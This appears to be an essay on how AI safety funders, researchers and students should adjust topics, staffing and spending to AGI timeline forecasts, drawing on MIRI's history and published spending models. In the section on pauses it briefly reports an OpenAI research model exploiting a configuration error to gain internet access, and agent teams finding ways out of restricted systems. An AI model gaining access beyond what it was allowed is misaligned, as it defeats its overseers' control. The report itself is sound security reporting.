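MIRI (2016) announced in May that three people, half its team, would work on a new agenda about what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time led to AGI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research areas, including how to get a system to recognize when its training doesn't settle a new case and how to limit its side effects.

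In a talk that August, MIRI (2016) said it assumed that AGI might arrive within 20 years and might resemble existing machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the agenda was meant to help more if both turned out to be true. MIRI kept the other half of its research time on the older theory, which assumed much less about when AGI would come or how it would work.

The new agenda started slowly. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* compares each area's progress with a forecast, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The two areas that covered most of the new work scored 1 and 2, against forecasts of 3 for both. All three areas of the older theory met or beat their forecasts. The older work included MIRI's biggest result of 2016, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. MIRI scored its own work, and the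 new agenda had existed for only about eight months, so these scores are weak evidence that the topics were bad.

In 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI would probably come somewhat sooner than they had thought. One reason was that AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people. MIRI said that shorter timelines changed which research was likely to pay off in time and made AGI more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time.

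MIRI had reasons besides that forecast for its next research programme. Starting in 2017, it looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks trained in the usual way. It thought an AGI built like existing systems would be too opaque to align, however much others improved those systems' reliability. It also believed the work could make good use of software engineers, which would let the team grow faster, and it called haste "essential".

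MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of moving costs during the pandemic. Executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly given when they expected AGI. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

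After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023. It said this was mainly because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had responded better to its warnings than it had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI kept some research going, but by December 2024 it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier research (MIRI, 2024).

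One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, particularly technical work that could support safety standards, because she thought research was what MIRI could do better than others. A commenter on the announcement thought a solution within ten years was still possible, since only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. On that view, slow progress so far is weak evidence of how quickly a new idea could succeed.

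In 2016, MIRI assumed that AGI might grow out of machine learning. That assumption looks much better now, but choosing topics to fit it didn't produce quick results. A group can use a forecast to estimate when its research has to be ready, but it also needs some evidence that it can make progress on the topic. MIRI's yearly scores were an easy way to collect this evidence, and other groups could adopt the practice.

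MIRI also kept most of its later research private, partly to avoid speeding up AI. That makes it much harder to hand the research over to AI. If the work MIRI left unfinished in 2020 had been published, any researcher with a capable model could try to continue it, but now only MIRI can decide whether anyone does.

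## When to move money and staff, and when not to

A topic can be better than a group's current one and still not be worth switching to. The scores in the worked example compared a year of work on one topic with a year on another, and did not include the losses from switching. People who switch lose expertise, abandon projects and may leave students without a supervisor.

### What a move costs

Suppose a researcher gets nothing useful done for the first six months after switching topics. If she plans to give the new topic N years, including those six months, it has to be better than the old one by a factor of

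N / (N − 0.5)

| Years given to the new topic | How much better it has to be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 5% |

News that AGI is close therefore makes quick topics more attractive, but it also means researchers have less time to recover what they lose by moving.

In the worked example, moving every date one year earlier put automating safety research ahead of theory by 6.55 to 5.75, or 14%. At that rate, a theorist who loses six months by switching needs about four years in the new topic to make up for them. But work in the later years only counts if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and in that case theory is worth more than its average score. If arrival dates are spread evenly within each period, five more years of theory are worth about 25 on the example's scale, while switching to automation is worth about 18. Even a newcomer, who loses no time by switching,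 would get only 21 from five years of automation. Automation's lead holds for a year of work starting now, so it is a better reason for a short project than for a change of career.

Unfinished projects need a separate calculation. Suppose a researcher has spent eighteen months on a project that needs six more and will be worth two years of her ordinary work once complete. She can't get the eighteen months back, but finishing would produce two years' worth of results in half a year. She should therefore leave early only for a topic at least four times as valuable as her usual one for the same amount of time. She has much less reason to stay with a project that has barely begun and needs five more years.

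Training programmes are slow to recover from a pause. If newcomers need about 2.5 years to gain experience, a programme that stops admitting people in 2027 and reopens in 2029 would produce no experienced researchers between mid-2029 and mid-2031.

A field can often change its mix of topics without anyone switching. In the worked example, a one-year shift cut theory's best share of the work from 27.6% to 24.2%. If nobody left theory but every newcomer joined another topic, theory's share would fall to 24.2% once the field had grown by 14%. That takes about seven months if the field grows 25% a year, and seventeen months if it grows 10%.

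### How fast a funder should spend

Funders can save money for later, but they can't save researchers' time. Spending quickly guards against the risk that AGI comes early, while saving allows larger grants if it comes late.

Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is a constant h, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, only work done before AGI counts, and money left over when AGI arrives is worthless. The best plan is then to spend a share h of the fund every year. The return on investments doesn't affect this share, because it raises later spending by the same proportion under every plan.

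The return matters if the value of extra spending falls more slowly. Suppose the good done in a year is proportional to spending raised to the power η, a number between 0 and 1, and investments return r a year. The best share to spend is then

(h − η × r) / (1 − η)

| Yearly chance of AGI | Doubling rule | η = 0.3, return 8.5% | η = 0.3, return 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 2% | save everything |
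| 7.5% | 7.5% | 7% | 2% |
| 15% | 15% | 18% | 13% |

In the illustrative forecast, the chance of AGI averages 7.5% a year from 2027 to 2030, so under the doubling rule a $100 million fund would spend $7.5 million a year. The extra 0.4 percentage points from a permanent 10% rise in research compute would add only $100,000 to the yearly budget. Moving every date a year earlier would add $1 million.

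#### Two published models

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a funder who decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If too little research has been done by the time it arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder gets value equal to the logarithm of the money left over.

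With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't come. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, so the funder spent much faster, sometimes everything at once. Even in that version, the funder spent faster when the AGI date was closer.

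The same model can describe staff, with recruitment as the investment. If the field has 1% of the people it needs, recruitment returns 20% a year and the median AGI date is 2050, the best plan in the model is to only recruit until 2050. Under that plan, the field does no research in the half of cases where AGI comes sooner. The plan is presumably still best because such a small field would fail anyway in those cases. A funder who thinks a small field could succeed should reject the plan.

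Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model with about forty adjustable inputs. Their funder buys both research and influence over AI developers. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to the growth of research and 15% to the growth of influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half in 2.8 years. The funder chooses the spending that maximizes

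∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well. Q(t) rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes.

The table gives the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund, for three levels of difficulty in making AGI go well.

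| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The last two figures in the "hard" column are especially rough, since the article elsewhere gives 6% and 9%. The pattern comes partly from the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is further away, the funder can save and reach that part later.

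Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that it should spend at least 5%. In a preliminary simulation that treated most inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4–6%. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after.

In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer, but if AGI is about a decade away, the rate is 5% a year in one and 25–35% in the other. This is partly because leftover money has value only in the decade-by-decade model, and partly because Cook and Corlouer's funder has to keep replacing influence that fades. The shared conclusion is therefore much more reliable than any particular rate.

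#### Where the models break

Both models treat all safety donors as one funder, but a donor who spends more may lead others to spend less. A commenter who had modelled this as a game between donors reached different conclusions from Cook and Corlouer. He also found that in their model, the value of spending in a final emergency depended on whether they counted in dollars or millions of dollars. They replied that their main results assumed no emergency spending.

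Research by people outside the community is also missing, which Cook and Corlouer consider their model's biggest weakness. Neither model lets spending change the date of AGI. There is also a limit to how quickly money can be turned into good research, and one reader suspected that very fast spending would do harm by making the community look wasteful.

Saved money can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion in the effective altruism community in October 2022, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. His exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

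Most funders would gain more from choosing better projects than from perfecting their spending rate. Even if the model is right, the best spending schedule usually does only 5–15% more good than spending just the fund's investment returns. By contrast, in the earlier example of an overcrowded field, an extra year of work on the neglected topic was worth 5.6 times as much as one on the crowded topic.

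### The case for staying put

Forecasts can reverse before a shift in money or staff produces results. In 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for automated coding by several years, then in November 2026 it moved its forecasts much earlier. A researcher who switched topics after each change and lost six months each time would have lost a year of work.

A wrong forecast can also damage credibility. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected this to become a problem in 2027, because many news outlets had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. Since METR's assessment, the scenario's lead author and his colleagues have again named 2027 as the year for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Safety groups that publicly reorganize around that date also risk their credibility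 if the year passes without one.

Long programmes need to start early. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance that even Ord didn't recognize, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Hiring a large staff at the last minute could not have produced either result.

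The chance that AGI arrives before slow work pays off reduces the value of that work less than people may assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when the option that seems best before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after considering them.

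The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. Under the illustrative forecast, a five-year project keeps 66% of its value, but it would keep less than half under a forecast that gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Ord also notes that the neglect of safety work today can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

### The case for moving

A group that puts off work meant for late AGI can usually return to it, but if AGI comes in 2028, it can't go back and do the urgent work it skipped in 2027. But delay still makes the longer project less likely to finish in time. In the earlier example, a group that did two years of urgent work first lowered its five-year project's chance of finishing before AGI from 66% to 58%. If changing topics takes six months each way, the group gets only eighteen months of urgent work and restarts the project in mid-2029, with a 56% chance of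 finishing in time. The project loses about 15% of its expected value, so the urgent work has to be worth more than that.

Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks it does too little of this work. He argues that much safety work, including policy research, is most useful if transformative AI is more than fifteen years away. Ideally, people would spend 10–20 years building a field and reaching a consensus before campaigning for it, but by then it might be too late. He would rather more people drafted laws and briefed politicians now. He cites an estimate that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates, and he guesses that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much funding as research.

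This seems to contradict Ord, who fears that the field already bets too heavily on AGI arriving early. But they may be describing different things, since Ord mostly notices how many people call for urgent work, while Dickens looks at which activities get money. Dickens also says he has no background in policy and didn't seriously try to estimate total spending. If he is right, the fastest response is to fund people who already know how to draft laws, since retraining theorists would take too long if timelines are short.

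### A funder, a senior researcher and a student

A funder can redirect new grants without cancelling existing ones. It should let useful projects finish, keep training programmes open at a reduced size if necessary, and put new money into work that will produce results soon. Forethought advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve. Its examples of grants that need time include reaching high-school and college students, and supporting candidates for state offices who may later win more influential ones.

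The reserve shouldn't consist mainly of shares in today's leading AI companies. Forethought thinks that if AGI comes late, those companies are more likely to have lost value in a crash or been overtaken by rivals. A funder who held these shares to prepare for late AGI could therefore lose the money in the scenario it was saved for.

A senior researcher stands to lose the most expertise by changing topics, but may also be one of the few people who can do urgent work immediately. Moving makes sense if she can adapt her skills within weeks, as she might when going from interpretability to testing. If she would need six months to retrain and her current project is nearly finished, she should finish it. She can also help without moving, by advising an urgent project one day a week.

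Students lose little by changing topics, but they have more to gain from training. Delaney points out that many people in the field are still junior and will have much more influence if AGI comes later. The case for training is weaker if AGI comes early, and tlevin's post shows how easily the conclusion can reverse.

In tlevin's example, a student can take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036. If AGI arrives at the end of 2033, five years of work with the degree have the same total impact as seven years without it.

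By Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will come, the student misses 15% of them while studying and gains 40% on the 45% that fall between 2029 and 2036. That gain is worth 18%, so the degree is the better choice. But tlevin then assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage, which makes the degree clearly the worse choice, as would any multiple above 1.2. The example also assumes that a beginner is as useful in 2027 as in later years. If beginners did half as much good in those first two years, and the degree made up for the missed experience, the break-even multiple would be 2.4. A short course, or a job with good supervision, avoids much of this risk.

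### Which news should change a plan

Before moving money or staff, a group needs evidence of a lasting change large enough to alter what it does. In the topic example, a permanent rise of 36% to 71% changed the leading topic at the two faster growth rates. For research compute, the relevant measure is the growth rate over several years. For example, OpenAI's 2025 projection had its compute growth slowing after 2028. Contracts that kept compute growing at the old rate after that date would matter far more than a larger budget for 2027 alone.

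Evidence that AI is doing more of the research can justify a faster response. METR's assessment of Anthropic already justifies one, and similar results from a second company would show that Anthropic isn't an exception. A group could also track whether each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research 15% more productive, the level at which Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to sustain itself.

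Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models after initial training has changed over time, and has proposed this as a way to measure the pace of AI progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If it suddenly began to fall faster, that would reveal better algorithms or more compute before a product appeared. But the measure would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after initial training, and outsiders would have to trust the company's figures. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI will allow some form of embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company and could check these figures.

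### Pauses and calls to slow down

Rules and pauses can shift AGI timelines much more than investment does, but those in 2026 have been short. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Teams of AI agents then searched for ways out of OpenAI's restricted systems and found several, including previously unknown software flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

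BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. Anyone who lengthened their timelines because of the pause, and waited for news of the restart before revising them, would have been wrong for longer than the pause lasted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also called in September for the industry to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, was sceptical of such calls and suggested that an expensive race for the largest models may not be a good sales pitch. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that METR's assessment showed Anthropic speeding up despite Amodei's call.

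Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait until January to start initial training of its next leading model, at least six weeks later than planned, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, which he admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

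The table shows how much research compute companies would permanently need in order to cancel a delay that affected the entire frontier.

| Delay | If compute grows 5 times a year | If it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 5% more | 3% more |
| 6 weeks | 20% more | 11% more |
| 1 year | 5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 2 years | 25 times as much | 6.25 times as much |

The real delays were smaller than the first two rows imply, because only one company paused each time and its rivals kept working. An industry-wide slowdown that gave people an extra year or two would have a much larger effect. In the illustrative forecast, a one-year delay lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 30% to 22.5%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 15%. The 10% rise in compute changes that chance by 0.4 percentage points. In the topic example, a one-year delay would increase theory's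 lead over automating safety research from 0.4 to 1.6.

Nobody has yet secured a slowdown of that size. Amodei wants US law to require outside testing, embedded evaluators and risk assessments before each new training run, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind every company. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. A safety group should revise its timelines if a law with enforceable limits passes or the leading companies agree to delays that outsiders can verify, but not in response to an essay or a six-week delay at one company.

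The timing of a pause also affects which work is useful. Bostrom (2026) judges the question by the interests of people alive today and often finds it best to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Groups that expect a brief pause before full deployment should prepare tests and fixes they can apply within weeks, since there would be no time to start a new field of research.

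Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are following. If they need six months to become fully productive, the delay may end long before then. The move will do much more good if they stay after training resumes.

### Common errors

Some groups react to funding headlines. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, about 11% of what the four largest data-centre operators plan to spend this year. A share sale happens once, and a temporary increase in research compute brings AGI forward by far less than a permanent one. Forecasts may also have included the money already. Someone who treated the sale as a permanent 11% increase would wrongly move their AGI forecast 24 to 42 days earlier. A plan that changes within days of such news, with no new growth rate in it, probably contains this error.

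The same mistake can come from treating dollars as compute. Some of Anthropic's money will pay for salaries and customer service, and higher prices for scarce memory chips will use up some of the rest. If the company had spent it all on memory at the rates seen this year, most of it would have bought no additional chips. A budget document contains this error if it derives an AGI date from a sum of money without estimating how many more chips researchers will be able to use.

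Copying other groups can do more damage, because each group that joins a topic makes it a worse choice for the next. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, with 195 in testing and 276 in theory, and a one-year shift means about 242 should work on each. If ten groups notice the same gap and each moves 15 theorists into testing, testing ends up with 345 people and theory with 126. Under the doubling rule, one more researcher would then do 2.7 times as much good in theory as in testing. A group can spot the problem by asking why it chose its topic. If the main reason is that respected colleagues chose it too, the group should find out how many others are about to choose it.
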